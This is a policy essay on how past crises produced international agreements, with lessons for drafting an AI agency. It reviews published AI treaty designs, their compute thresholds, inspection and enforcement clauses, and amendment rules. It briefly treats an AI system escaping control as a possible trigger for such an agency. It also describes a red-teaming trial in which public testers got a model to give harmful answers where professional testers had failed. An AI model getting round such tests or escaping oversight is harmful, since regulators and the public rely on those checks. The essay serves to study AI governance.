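A prepared text could have saved at most roughly 14 months, the time spent on the zero draft. Governments would still have needed 27 months to bargain over the result. So a draft of that kind would decide the outcome only if attention lasted long enough to finish the talks with it (27 months from their start) but not without it (41 months). To finish in 12 months, governments would also have to cut the bargaining by more than half.

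The 12-month figure is an assumption. Congress passed a law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, and an *A* of 17 would lower the required saving from 29 months to 24. Attention also fades gradually. The pandemic talks continued long after most voters had stopped thinking about COVID-19, but they lost agreement on the hard clauses. A draft that saves a year might therefore preserve agreement on some of those clauses, even if the whole treaty still took longer than the opening lasted.

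Wilkinson and colleagues' proposal for separable parts addresses the 41 instead. If governments need only articles on reporting accidents, they can finish in months, as they did after Chernobyl. But the time a ready-made draft saves matters less for such a short text, because diplomats could probably write one during the emergency.

A prepared text can shorten the work of drafting, defining terms, listing the issues and estimating what each option would cost. It can do little to shorten the time governments take to decide to negotiate. That decision took 22 months after COVID-19 and most of the seven years before Kigali. A prepared text also can't settle who pays and who benefits unless governments have already bargained over it. Delegates can agree on a formula that leaves the dates and percentages blank, but most of the dispute is over those dates and percentages.

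Ratification is also largely beyond a drafter's control. The Havana charter went 33 months without a vote in Congress after governments had agreed on the text. Drafters can shorten this stage only by requiring less of governments, as in GATT, which let them apply its rules provisionally under their existing laws. An AI agreement could include a similar clause, but under it presidents and ministers could use only the powers they already had over AI companies.

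While waiting for an opening, planners might save more time by estimating what rival proposals would achieve and cost than by polishing draft articles. In the Kigali negotiations, the technical panel produced such estimates for each proposal, so delegates could at least argue from the same figures. Governments negotiating over AI would probably face a dispute like the one over the pandemic annex, because poorer countries would want access to the technology in return for accepting limits. Economists and engineers could start estimating now what several versions of that exchange would cost and who would pay.

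## What existing bodies and shelved plans did in later crises

The quickest agreements all went through existing bodies, but most of those bodies also had written plans, so either the staff or the plans could explain the speed. Useful questions are who wrote each plan, what governments changed in it, and which officials had more power after the crisis.

### Chernobyl and the reporting guidelines

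On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government announced it only two days later, after engineers in Sweden had detected radioactive dust that did not come from their own plant. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed an international system for reporting such accidents. A week later the IAEA's board called for government experts to draft two conventions, and they finished the drafts in less than four weeks that summer. Member states adopted both at a special session that ended on 26 September. One convention requires governments to report nuclear accidents, and the other sets out how they ask for and offer help.

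The experts could work from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had issued on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, roughly one set for each convention. An IAEA volume of records reprints both sets alongside the experts' working drafts. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the 1985 guidelines, which the Soviet Union had helped to draft, served as the basis for the new agreement.

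Soviet officials therefore had a reporting procedure that their own government had helped to write, but they did not follow it. The guidelines failed their first serious test as a plan for handling an accident. Afterwards they served as a first draft of a treaty, because the accident had made governments willing to accept binding obligations.

Governments accepted the duty to report partly because they kept it narrow. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*, the duty covers accidents that could send enough radioactive material across a border to affect another state's safety. A government need not report an accident if it expects the effects to stay within its own borders. A separate article makes reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, although the five nuclear powers declared that they would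 report those too. The other convention, on assistance, requires a government to answer a request for help promptly, but not to provide any.

Delegates referred further proposals to the IAEA's board for later discussion. The agency had published voluntary safety codes for power stations since the 1970s, but governments did not adopt a binding treaty on reactor safety until 1994. That treaty relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and does not require inspections. The IAEA had existing texts on both reporting and safety, but agreement on safety took eight years, compared with five months for reporting.

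It is unclear whether the new agreement would have made a difference in April. The head of the Soviet delegation, Boris Shcherbina, said the delay happened because officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that contamination would cross the border. If he was right, the duty to report would not have applied until they realised that it would. If he was covering for a government that wanted to hide the accident, another government could give the same excuse under the convention. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, but no government reported an accident. Scientists traced the probable source to the southern Urals, and Russia denied it.

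Neighbouring countries could at least measure the ruthenium, as Sweden had measured the dust. An AI accident might leave nothing for another country's instruments to detect, so an AI treaty that let each government decide which incidents were serious would be weaker than the nuclear treaty.

The IAEA gained a little more power from the crisis. It now receives reports, passes them on and helps arrange assistance, but it cannot enter a damaged plant without an invitation.

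### What was new in 2009 and 2010

The G7 governments created the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that finance ministries, central banks and regulators could share information. In April 2008 it gave the G7 a report on what had gone wrong in the credit markets, with 67 recommendations. Lehman Brothers, an American investment bank, collapsed that September. At their London summit in April 2009, the G20 leaders enlarged the forum and renamed it the Financial Stability Board.

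Bank capital rules have a similar history. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors formed in 1974, finished the Basel II standards in 2004, and American banks had barely begun to apply them when the crisis came. The committee published the main text of Basel III in December 2010, 27 months after Lehman failed. Both sets of rules state capital as a share of risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts in full and a safe one at a fraction of its value.

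| | Before the crisis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| National members of the forum or board | 12 economies, mostly rich | 24, including China, India and Brazil |
| Chair and office | Mario Draghi; Basel | The same |
| Legal force of its decisions | None | None, but members promise to apply its standards and review one another |
| Minimum common equity (shareholders' money) | 2 per cent | 4.5 per cent, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent |
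| Minimum total capital | 8 per cent | 8 per cent, plus the same buffer |
| Limit regardless of risk weights | None | Capital of at least 3 per cent of total exposure |
| Cash in case of a run | No common standard | Enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress |

A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needed $2 billion of common equity under Basel II and needs $7 billion, including the buffer, under Basel III. The real increase was larger, because the Basel Committee also tightened its definition of equity. The leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, was new as an international rule, but the United States and Canada already applied one to their own banks. The common standards for liquid assets were the most original part of Basel III.

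The Financial Stability Board was mostly an existing body with a new name and more members, while Basel III added substantial rules to an old framework. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that poorer countries still had little say, but eleven large economies from outside the rich world gained seats on the board. The crisis probably changed who took part in decisions more than what they could decide.

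Starting from Basel II gave supervisors a vocabulary and a structure that they would have needed years to build, but it also kept that agreement's most disputed choice in place for another decade. Basel II let large banks estimate their risks with their own models, and critics blamed this for some of the losses. Basel III kept the models, and the committee did not agree on a firm limit to what banks could gain from them until December 2017.

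One later addition resembles the red lines proposed for AI. Regulators score the largest banks, and a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision, planning requirements and a capital surcharge. Regulators could agree on the scores because they already collected figures on each bank's size, foreign business and dealings with other banks. No regulator has comparable figures for AI developers.

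### A homeland security agency, eight months early

In 1998 the US Defense Secretary, William Cohen, chartered a commission on national security led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman. Its third and final report appeared on 31 January 2001. The *Executive Summary of U.S. Commission on National Security Report* (Washington File, 2001) warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years and that the government had no coherent structure for dealing with one.

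The commission proposed a National Homeland Security Agency whose director would have Cabinet rank. It would build the agency around the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which handles disasters, and add the Coast Guard, the Customs Service and the Border Patrol. A member of the House introduced a similar bill in March, and a Senate panel took evidence on 3 April (U.S. Senate, *Homeland Defense*, 2001), but neither led to a vote. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* counts the commission's report among several early warnings that went unheeded.

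Ten days after the attacks of 11 September, another Senate committee held a hearing on whether the government had the right organisation for the threat. The printed record, Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Responding to Homeland Threats* (2001), includes the commission's report. This is almost exactly what Kingdon's theory predicts, because a finished solution already existed when legislators were looking for one.

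President George W. Bush, however, did not want a new department, and on 8 October he set up a coordinating office in the White House instead. This was closer to a rival plan for a White House office against terrorism, which an advisory panel under Governor James Gilmore of Virginia had proposed in December 2000. With two plans available, the president began with the one that was easier for him to adopt. He changed his mind in June 2002, when Congress seemed likely to pass a bill of its own. The debate then stalled over whether the department's staff would keep their union rights, and Bush signed the Homeland Security Act only on 25 November 2002, after the midterm elections.

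The new department took in all four organisations that the commission had named, along with others such as the Secret Service and the agency that screens airline passengers. In total it combined 22 agencies and about 170,000 staff. A small White House group had drawn up this longer list in the spring of 2002.

The change in size mattered for FEMA, which the commission had intended as the core of its proposed agency but which became one of 22 parts. After FEMA responded poorly to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress restored some of its independence. Even if the merger was to blame for that failure, the commission had proposed a smaller agency that was more focused on disasters.

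Homeland security was only one of the report's five subjects. The commission also wanted to double federal spending on research by 2010, rebuild the State Department and abolish the National Economic Council, a White House policy office that still exists. After the attacks, Congress took up the chapter on homeland security and left most of the rest, although the commission had not designed the report to be used selectively.

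In this case the ready plan deserves moderate credit at most. Earlier administrations had considered merging the border agencies, so somebody would probably have suggested it in 2001 anyway. The commission added detail and a respectable bipartisan source for the idea, and officials had already heard the argument at hearings. The law still took fourteen months, much of it because of the president's reluctance and the dispute over union rights.

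### The memo behind the glass

The US Treasury's plan for the banks is a clearer test, because officials wrote it for an emergency and turned to it during one. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff for policy options in February 2008, according to *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (Jester, Nason and Norton, 2018), an account by three people who worked on the rescue. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March. Phillip Swagel and Neel Kashkari then wrote a memo that went through more than a dozen versions, according to Swagel's *The Financial Crisis* (2009). In April they and Paulson took it to Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve. They called it "Break the Glass", a name that Bank Director's *Break the Glass* explains by comparing the plan to a fire alarm behind glass.

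The memo offered four ways to strengthen banks that had lost money on mortgages, using a $500 billion government fund. The plan drew on an estimate that American financial institutions would lose $250 billion on mortgage securities. A mix of asset purchases, government investment and new private capital was expected to roughly cover the losses.

They then shelved the plan. The economy was still growing, and Swagel could not imagine Congress approving such a fund. Jester and colleagues add that a refusal might have set off the collapse that the Treasury wanted to prevent. The bank rescue plan therefore had to stay private, unlike a draft treaty on AI.

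Lehman failed on 15 September 2008. Two nights later Treasury and Federal Reserve staff went through their options again, most of which dated from that spring. On 18 September Paulson and Bernanke asked the leaders of Congress for $700 billion to buy troubled assets. The House rejected the bill on 29 September, and share prices fell almost 9 per cent that day. An amended version became law on 3 October.

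| Option in the April memo | What the government had done by early 2009 |
|---|---|
| Buy troubled mortgage assets from banks | Congress approved it; the Treasury prepared auctions and cancelled them before the first |
| Insure the assets | The Treasury and the Federal Reserve did this for some assets of Citigroup and Bank of America |
| Buy stakes in banks | The main programme, worth $250 billion, which began with nine large banks on 13 October |
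| Refinance risky mortgages with a federal guarantee | Not at the scale the memo envisaged; the next administration subsidised mortgage payments instead |

Paulson had favoured buying assets and disliked anything that looked like nationalisation. Within days of the law passing, his staff concluded that asset purchases would be too slow. They had more than 20,000 different mortgage securities to price and could not hold the first auction before December, and Swagel expected later auctions to buy only $5 billion to $10 billion a month. At that rate, spending $250 billion would have taken two to four years. Jester and colleagues also estimated that a dollar invested in a bank would support $8 to $12 of lending, while a dollar spent on assets would buy only a dollar's worth of them.

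The memo included the option that the Treasury used, but not a design for it. Staff had worked for some time on a scheme to match private investment, which was useless because private investors had vanished. They wrote the terms of the actual programme between 9 and 13 October. The memo saved little drafting time, but because of it the people involved had already argued about buying stakes in banks and knew the objections.

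One clause in the law probably mattered more than the memo. Besides mortgage assets, it let the Treasury buy any other financial instrument if the Secretary, after consulting Bernanke, judged the purchase necessary for financial stability. Jester and colleagues had wanted broad authority because they doubted the asset plan. The Treasury later used the same clause to invest in car makers. This suggests that if the drafters of an AI charter misjudge the coming crisis, a broad power given to a named official can work better than a detailed procedure.

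Critics could say that the memo did harm because it tied Paulson to the weaker idea for the first weeks. Swagel argues that Congress would never have approved a request to buy stakes in banks, and insists that Paulson sincerely meant to buy assets. Both may be right, in which case the request that could pass was the less useful one. It is also unclear how much the Treasury needed the memo, since it could have taken the idea of investing in banks from Britain, which announced its own plan on 8 October. Swagel and the three other officials had reason to show that the Treasury had prepared, and Swagel concedes that his account will look defensive.

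The rescue moved power from the Federal Reserve to the Treasury, in line with the memo's view that this was proper for a shortage of capital, but it remained subject to oversight. The first draft of the law, three pages long, would have barred courts from reviewing the Secretary's decisions. Congress replaced this within two weeks and added a special inspector general, a congressional panel and audits by the Government Accountability Office. Legislators can evidently reject a clause that alarms them even when they are in a hurry, at least when the draft is short.

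On 31 March 2008 the Treasury published another plan, the *Blueprint for a Modernized Financial Regulatory Structure*, a long-term design that staff had been preparing since before the crisis. In September nobody thought it was the time for such reforms, and officials only tried not to contradict the *Blueprint*. When Congress rewrote the rules in 2010, it abolished one weak regulator, as the *Blueprint* had recommended, but did not merge the two agencies that oversee securities and futures. Officials used the short memo on emergency options within six months, but the *Blueprint* had little visible effect.

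### Chatham House's three cases

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House base their advice on three crises, which they studied through published sources and interviews with experts. They picked the financial crisis, the WannaCry attack and COVID-19 to vary the global impact and the type of response. They conclude that the response of 2008 succeeded because it met four conditions at once:

- The harm was symmetric, meaning that it fell on all the major powers.
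- Capable institutions already existed.
- People agreed on the facts.
- A few officials held concentrated authority and could act quickly.

On this account, WannaCry was a successful case within Britain for similar reasons, while COVID-19 did not meet the conditions. The conditions are not quite settled, because the account's closing list of what to look for in a crisis omits concentrated authority and adds respected technical expertise.

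The study includes a failure, so it avoids the main weakness of studies that collect only successes. But three cases are too few to test four conditions, since they cover at most three of the sixteen ways those conditions can be present or absent. The financial crisis is supposed to have met all four and COVID-19 none, so any one of them could explain the difference in outcomes. Isolating the effect of symmetric harm, for instance, would require two crises that differed in that condition and were alike in everything else.

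The verdicts on each case are also open to question. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, experts in 2008 understood how the crisis spread. But Swagel recalls that the day Lehman went bankrupt felt like a good day at the Treasury, and that officials did not foresee the run on money-market funds that followed. Authority was not very concentrated either, since the House voted down the rescue and the Treasury could not legally force a bank to take its money. Officials gained much of their clarity and power during the crisis, and it is easy to assume in hindsight that they had both from the start.

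Even within Britain, the response to WannaCry was a mixed success. Attackers used a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed two months before, and many hospitals had not installed the update. Some health trusts shut down their systems because central advice came too late. The attack ended quickly partly through luck, as an independent researcher stopped it the same evening by registering an internet address that the software was checking for. Britain afterwards centralised its response to cyber emergencies.

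Wilkinson and colleagues also say the attack clarified that states should not target hospitals and other critical infrastructure. The UN's expert group had already agreed norms on this in 2015. But in June 2017, a month after WannaCry, its successor failed to agree on a report, even though governments had both a recent shock and a ready text.

COVID-19 fits the four conditions less well than the study implies. The virus hit every major power, and the WHO already had binding rules on reporting outbreaks, the International Health Regulations. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that the WHO was too weak. That is not just hindsight, because outside reviewers had said much the same after the 2014 Ebola epidemic. But if "existing capacity" counts only when the institution is strong enough, and the main evidence of its strength is that it coped, the condition will always seem to be met in successes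 and not in other cases.

Crises outside the sample cast doubt on symmetric harm as a condition for agreement. Governments agreed on binding texts after Chernobyl, which contaminated the Soviet Union and parts of Europe but hardly affected the United States, and after the attacks of 2001, which struck one country. In each case the country most directly involved wanted an agreement, the Soviet Union to repair its reputation and the United States to get help against its attackers. Symmetric harm may still matter for an agreement as broad as Basel III, but a narrow one on reporting AI accidents might need only that the government of the country where the accident happened has a reason to cooperate.

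Existing capacity has the best record. An institution with relevant staff was present in every success that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, and in the nuclear and American cases. The WHO's experience shows, however, that such an institution does not guarantee success.

### Text, body or both

| Crisis | What was on paper | Who had written it | Body in place | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
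| Chernobyl | Guidelines on reporting and assistance | The IAEA, with member states | The IAEA | Two conventions in 5 months |
| 2008, international | Basel II and 67 recommendations | The bodies themselves | Basel Committee and Financial Stability Forum | A larger forum in 7 months, Basel III in 27 |
| 2008, United States | Memo with four options | Treasury staff | Treasury and Federal Reserve | A rescue fund within 3 weeks |
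| 11 September, homeland security | Two rival commission reports | Outside commissions with official mandates | Separate agencies | A department in 14 months |
| WannaCry | UN norms of 2015 | Government experts | A national centre in Britain, none internationally | Reforms in Britain, little elsewhere |
| COVID-19 | Health regulations and an influenza system | WHO members | The WHO | Amended regulations, and a Pandemic Agreement without its annex |

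All six rows of the table include both a text and an existing body, so a count cannot show which mattered more. The count also makes the texts look more useful than they were, because almost any field has guidelines or a commission report, and a historian who knows the outcome will find the one that resembles it. In the WannaCry row, for example, the norms had no connection with the reforms in Britain. Older cases provide the two combinations missing from the table. In 1956 Hammarskjöld had a secretariat but no plan for a force, and the planners of the International Monetary Fund had a text but no institution.

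In the fast cases, it is hard even in principle to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the body, because the body had produced the text and the people who had argued over the wording were there to use it. Kashkari, who helped write the Treasury's memo, went on to run the office that spent the money, and he would have known what the memo said without a copy. The benefit that seems to come from a document may come instead from a few officials having had to think the problem through.

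The American security plan is the best example of a detailed text written outside the bodies concerned, and it took the longest of the national cases. This is weak evidence that outside plans take longer, since reorganising 22 agencies is harder than setting up a fund. The president could also put the plan aside for nine months because no department had a stake in it, and the agencies that stood to lose their independence had reasons to resist.

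COVID-19 offers a closer comparison, because the WHO handled two texts after the same shock. In June 2024 its members adopted amendments to the existing Health Regulations, which among other things created a new level of alert for pandemics, and the amendments have since come into force for most countries. The Pandemic Agreement, a new text, is still incomplete. As with reactor safety after Chernobyl, what each text required of governments probably mattered more than the advantage of revising one they had already ratified, because negotiators put the dispute over pathogens and vaccines into the new agreement.

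## Whether an AI agency can be designed before the crisis is known

The US Treasury officials who wrote an emergency memo in April 2008 knew that the emergency would concern banks. People who draft a charter for an AI agency don't know whether the crisis that makes governments want one will be an epidemic, a market crash or the escape of an AI system, or how much computing power a dangerous system will need by then. Several have published drafts anyway, and some clauses in the oldest are already out of date.

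### MIRI's fifteen articles

MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the most detailed proposal. It gives each article a commentary and a list of precedents. Articles I and II set out the purpose and definitions, and Article III creates the governing bodies. Articles IV to VII cover training and chips, VIII and IX cover research, and X to XII cover intelligence, disputes and enforcement. The last three cover technical reviews, amendment and withdrawal.

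The articles aim to stop anyone from building superintelligence, defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability, so the articles restrict the steps that might lead to it. They treat an unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

The limits on training are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model:

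- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would ban training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval in advance and could use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10²², anyone could train a model without asking.
- Models that already existed could receive up to 10²³ FLOP of further training.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would start slightly below the leading models of that time. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the limit. People could keep using them, since developers had released many openly and nobody could recall the copies.

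The limit on chips would help enforce the limit on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The owner would keep the cluster and could still run existing models on it. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so people with small clusters could not practically train a forbidden model. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ in less than three hours, so inspectors would have to watch the large sites continuously.

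### Who would run it

The agency would have two organs. The Executive Council would initially consist of the United States and China and need consensus for every new measure. A Coalition Technical Body, under a Director-General serving a four-year term, would track chips, check how people use them and decide which research to restrict. Either council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

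Other countries could recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them, and they would take effect without anyone else's consent. A government such as India's or France's would be signing a text that two other governments could rewrite. Gruber's argument about why weaker states join applies here, because states that refused would lose access to AI chips.

Governments would have 120 days to find and register their clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A training run between the two thresholds would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, after the developer had opened all its code and data to the technical body. Either inspector could refuse, so a Chinese official could stop an American company's product, and vice versa. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks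 and fewer foreign visitors, but the inspections would still be very close to the kind that Wilkinson and colleagues thought China could not accept.

Scher and colleagues borrow the challenge inspection from the Chemical Weapons Convention for suspected secret sites. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and inspectors could make up to 20 such visits a year in any one country. But the council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

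The veto would also cover findings that a country had broken the rules, the issue on which Baruch had refused to compromise. MIRI's answer resembles Wallace's criticism of Baruch. Any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could act by itself. It should normally try sanctions first, but as a last resort it could use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat was gone, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action, but a council member that had ordered a strike could veto any finding against itself. This is an honest account of how enforcement between great powers works, but it lets the government that wants to strike judge the evidence.

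Countries outside the agreement could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. They could still rent computing time from monitored data centres in member countries, though the coalition might end that access too. China would object to Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips come from, signing as a state. The proposed solution is modelled on nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

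Scher and colleagues say that negotiators should treat their numbers "only as guesses". They leave many details to annexes that nobody has written, including the exact definition of an AI chip, the methods for monitoring chip factories and the procedure for certifying that a chip no longer works. They think devices that let inspectors monitor chips remotely and could resist tampering by a capable state are still probably two to five years away. Until then, people would have to do the inspections in person, and nobody has yet recruited them.

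In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe how governments might get there in stages, beginning with a joint American-Chinese declaration and some sharing of information about AI developments. Later the two governments would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential lists of high-risk systems, announce large training runs in advance and test ways of checking how chips are used. They present this as one hypothetical path, not a recommendation, but it is mostly what supporters of building institutions first would advise.

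### Three other designs

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, develop the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a proposal previously published in TIME. If a developer used more than a set amount of computation for training, auditors would examine its models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risks were unacceptable. The treaty is a compromise between drafting an agreement in advance and building up existing institutions, because it would give legal power to institutes that now depend on companies' goodwill.

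It is hard to decide what counts as unacceptable. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute has said its own tests cannot certify a system as safe. Some researchers would instead make developers prove that their systems are safe. These researchers admit that the ideal proof would explain how a model reaches its conclusions, which developers cannot yet do.

Finke's July 2026 workshop paper, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, concentrates on how a limit on AI should end. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, and found none that set conditions for the whole treaty to lapse once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

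The fourth and oldest is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The treaty would take effect 60 days after two countries ratified it, and it leaves the agency to later negotiations.

| Design | Trigger | Prohibited acts | Institution | Verification | Amendment | Exit | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Entry into force | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence; undeclared clusters above 16 H100s | Council of the United States and China, with a technical body | Chip registers, resident inspectors, challenge inspections, national intelligence | Council consensus; emergency changes last 30 days | 12 months' notice, and the state gives up its large chip clusters | Draft articles without annexes |
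| Scholefield and colleagues | A model passes the threshold | Development during an ordered pause | Network of AI safety institutes | Audits of models, security and management | Flexible, to follow research | A pause lasts while risks are unacceptable | Published design |
| Finke | Entry into force of an assumed limit | Training above the limit | New body that proposes conditions for relaxing it | Assumed, not designed | Limit rises as conditions are met | Five years, with a possible two more; 4 months' notice for one state | Analysis and recommendation |
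| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | Second ratification | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10²⁴ FLOP; human-level AI of any size | Left to negotiation | Self-reporting of hardware, with checks to follow | Yearly conference | 6 months' notice | Draft articles without an agency |

None of the triggers is a crisis. Governments could adopt any of these designs after a disaster or without one, but the designs include no procedure for deciding that an emergency has begun.

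The two newest designs also set their notice periods for opposite reasons. Finke worries that a country outside the agreement could catch up with its members. Developers have built a large AI data centre in as little as four months, so four months' notice would let members resume before an outsider overtook them. Scher and colleagues worry about the member that leaves, so they want twelve months' notice to give inspectors time to remove or disable its chips. The country would remain open to attack afterwards. Finke's version would probably attract more signatures, but if one power gave notice, its rival would have only four months to respond.

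Deciding how a limit should end is even harder, because governments may sign for different reasons. One may fear rogue AI and another mass unemployment, and each would want different proof that the danger had passed. Finke recommends setting up a body to propose conditions for ending the limit during its first five years. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. But with a fixed end date, companies that expect the limit to lapse can spend the last year preparing to race.

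Even a precise, checkable treaty condition can mislead. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers then opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relaxed its limits after the first result would have relied on misleading evidence.

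### How a fixed threshold ages

A training limit in FLOP is easier to measure than a dangerous ability, but what a given amount of computation can achieve keeps changing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If the yearly factor is *g*, a training run at the limit *T* does, after *t* years, what once took

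*T* × *g*ᵗ.

After two years of threefold yearly gains, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the day governments signed. Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer design behind today's language models was worth a factor of 7.2 by itself. A sixfold yearly gain is therefore a reasonable bad case, and it would make the same run equal to 36 × 10²⁴ FLOP after two years.

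The limit on chips becomes outdated in the same way. The last two columns below show how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that needs no monitoring, would take to train a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at signing.

| Years after signing | What a 10²⁴ FLOP run is worth, threefold gains | The same, sixfold gains | Days for 16 H100s, threefold gains | The same, sixfold gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
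| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁴ | 731 | 731 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 244 | 122 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 36 × 10²⁴ | 81 | 20 |
| 3 | 27 × 10²⁴ | 216 × 10²⁴ | 27 | 3 |

Without amendments, MIRI's two main thresholds would eventually let a training run too small to need approval produce a model as capable as those the agreement banned on its first day. The thresholds differ by a factor of 100, a gap that gains in training efficiency would close in about 4.2 years at threefold a year, or about 2.6 years at sixfold.

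The 2023 draft treaty and MIRI's draft agreement, written about two years apart, both ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, the newer limit allows a model that would have needed about nine times as much compute in 2023. The matching numbers are therefore not evidence of a stable consensus. MIRI had its own reasons for the figure, including the scale of the leading models.

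The older text's wording is also out of date. It would forbid anyone to possess or use a system above the limit. Few such systems existed at first, but the ban would now outlaw dozens of models, some of which anyone can download. The text also defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers increasingly train with shorter ones, so a company could argue that most of its operations do not count. MIRI's version counts the total in whatever format the developer uses, or the 16-bit equivalent if that is higher.

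Drafts also differ in their starting thresholds. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals for international agreements whose lowest thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. This gap equals more than eight years of threefold annual gains, so a drafter's choice of threshold may matter as much as the draft being several years old.

### What an amendment rule has to do

Suppose governments review the limit every *r* years and need *d* years to measure progress and agree on a new figure. Just before each new figure takes effect, the limit allows

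*g*^(*r* + *d*)

times as much as they intended. With a yearly review, as in the 2023 treaty, and no delay, that is 3 for threefold gains and 6 for sixfold. If agreeing takes six months, it rises to about 5 and 15. Some researchers whom Scholefield and colleagues cite want a review every couple of months, which with no delay would keep the error to about 1.2 or 1.35. No treaty conference meets that often, so a technical body would have to make the changes.

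MIRI's agreement provides such a body. Its Director-General could tighten the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If either the United States or China wanted more training, it could restore the old limits, which allow more every month, by objecting.

A safer rule would reverse this by lowering the limit automatically, perhaps to a third each year, unless the council agreed to hold it steady. Governments have accepted something close to this in the Montreal Protocol. If consensus fails, the parties can tighten the schedule by a two-thirds vote for gases already on the Protocol's lists, and the change binds every party without ratification.

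An automatic cut could be too strict. Suppose the ban on research worked and efficiency rose by only 50 percent a year. After two years efficiency would be 2.25 times its starting level, but the limit would have fallen to a ninth, making it four times as strict as intended. It would restrict medical researchers and other harmless users, and the council would have to vote to loosen it. A limit that is too strict is probably a better mistake to risk than one that is too loose, since the people it harmed would complain promptly, but governments keen on AI's benefits would find it hard to accept.

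Amendments also stop working once the limit is too low to enforce. To keep its original effect for two years, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to fewer than two if gains are threefold a year, and to less than half a chip if they are sixfold. Scher and colleagues expect that even clusters of under 100 chips may be quite difficult to find, and suggest that the limit might need to fall to eight. They also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If progress continues, ordinary home computers would eventually be powerful enough to do what the limit is meant to prevent, and the drafters do not want governments to monitor those.

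The agreement restricts research so that better methods stop appearing and the compute thresholds can stay where they are. Many readers will like this part of the agreement least. But research is much harder to police than data centres. About 5,000 researchers work at the leading companies, roughly 70,000 people attend the main conferences, and millions have some training in the field. If research continues despite the ban, the compute limits will fail a few years later, however good the amendment rule is. An agency built around a compute threshold may therefore be useful for only a few years, and its drafters should plan what will replace the threshold.

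### Three shocks

The drafts concentrate on training, and governments may face something else.

Suppose a terrorist group used an AI model to help make a disease, then released the disease. The model would almost certainly be one that already existed, perhaps an open one running on the group's own computers. MIRI's agreement would let people go on using it, and its training ban would apply only to later models. The technical body could test new models for similar abilities, and the safety institutes in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could pause their development. The 2023 treaty has the most useful clauses for the first week, which require governments to prepare and rehearse a plan for cutting off access to a dangerous model and leaders to have a hotline. But withdrawing an online service would do little if the attackers had their own copy. All four designs also lack rules on checking orders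 for synthetic DNA, sharing samples of the disease or deciding who investigates. Most of these tasks belong to health agencies.

Trading systems from several companies might react to one another until markets froze. The drafts would be of very little use in such a financial failure. The systems could all be below every training threshold, and MIRI's agreement encourages AI for specific applications. The hotline would help slightly, and auditors might have noticed a fault if one of the models was large enough to be audited. Finance ministers would want clauses on halting automated trading, finding out which firms used the same model and sharing losses across borders, but none of the drafts has them. Ministers might adopt a training limit anyway because a text was ready. The limit would not reopen the markets, and its failure might discredit it for a later crisis in which it would be useful.

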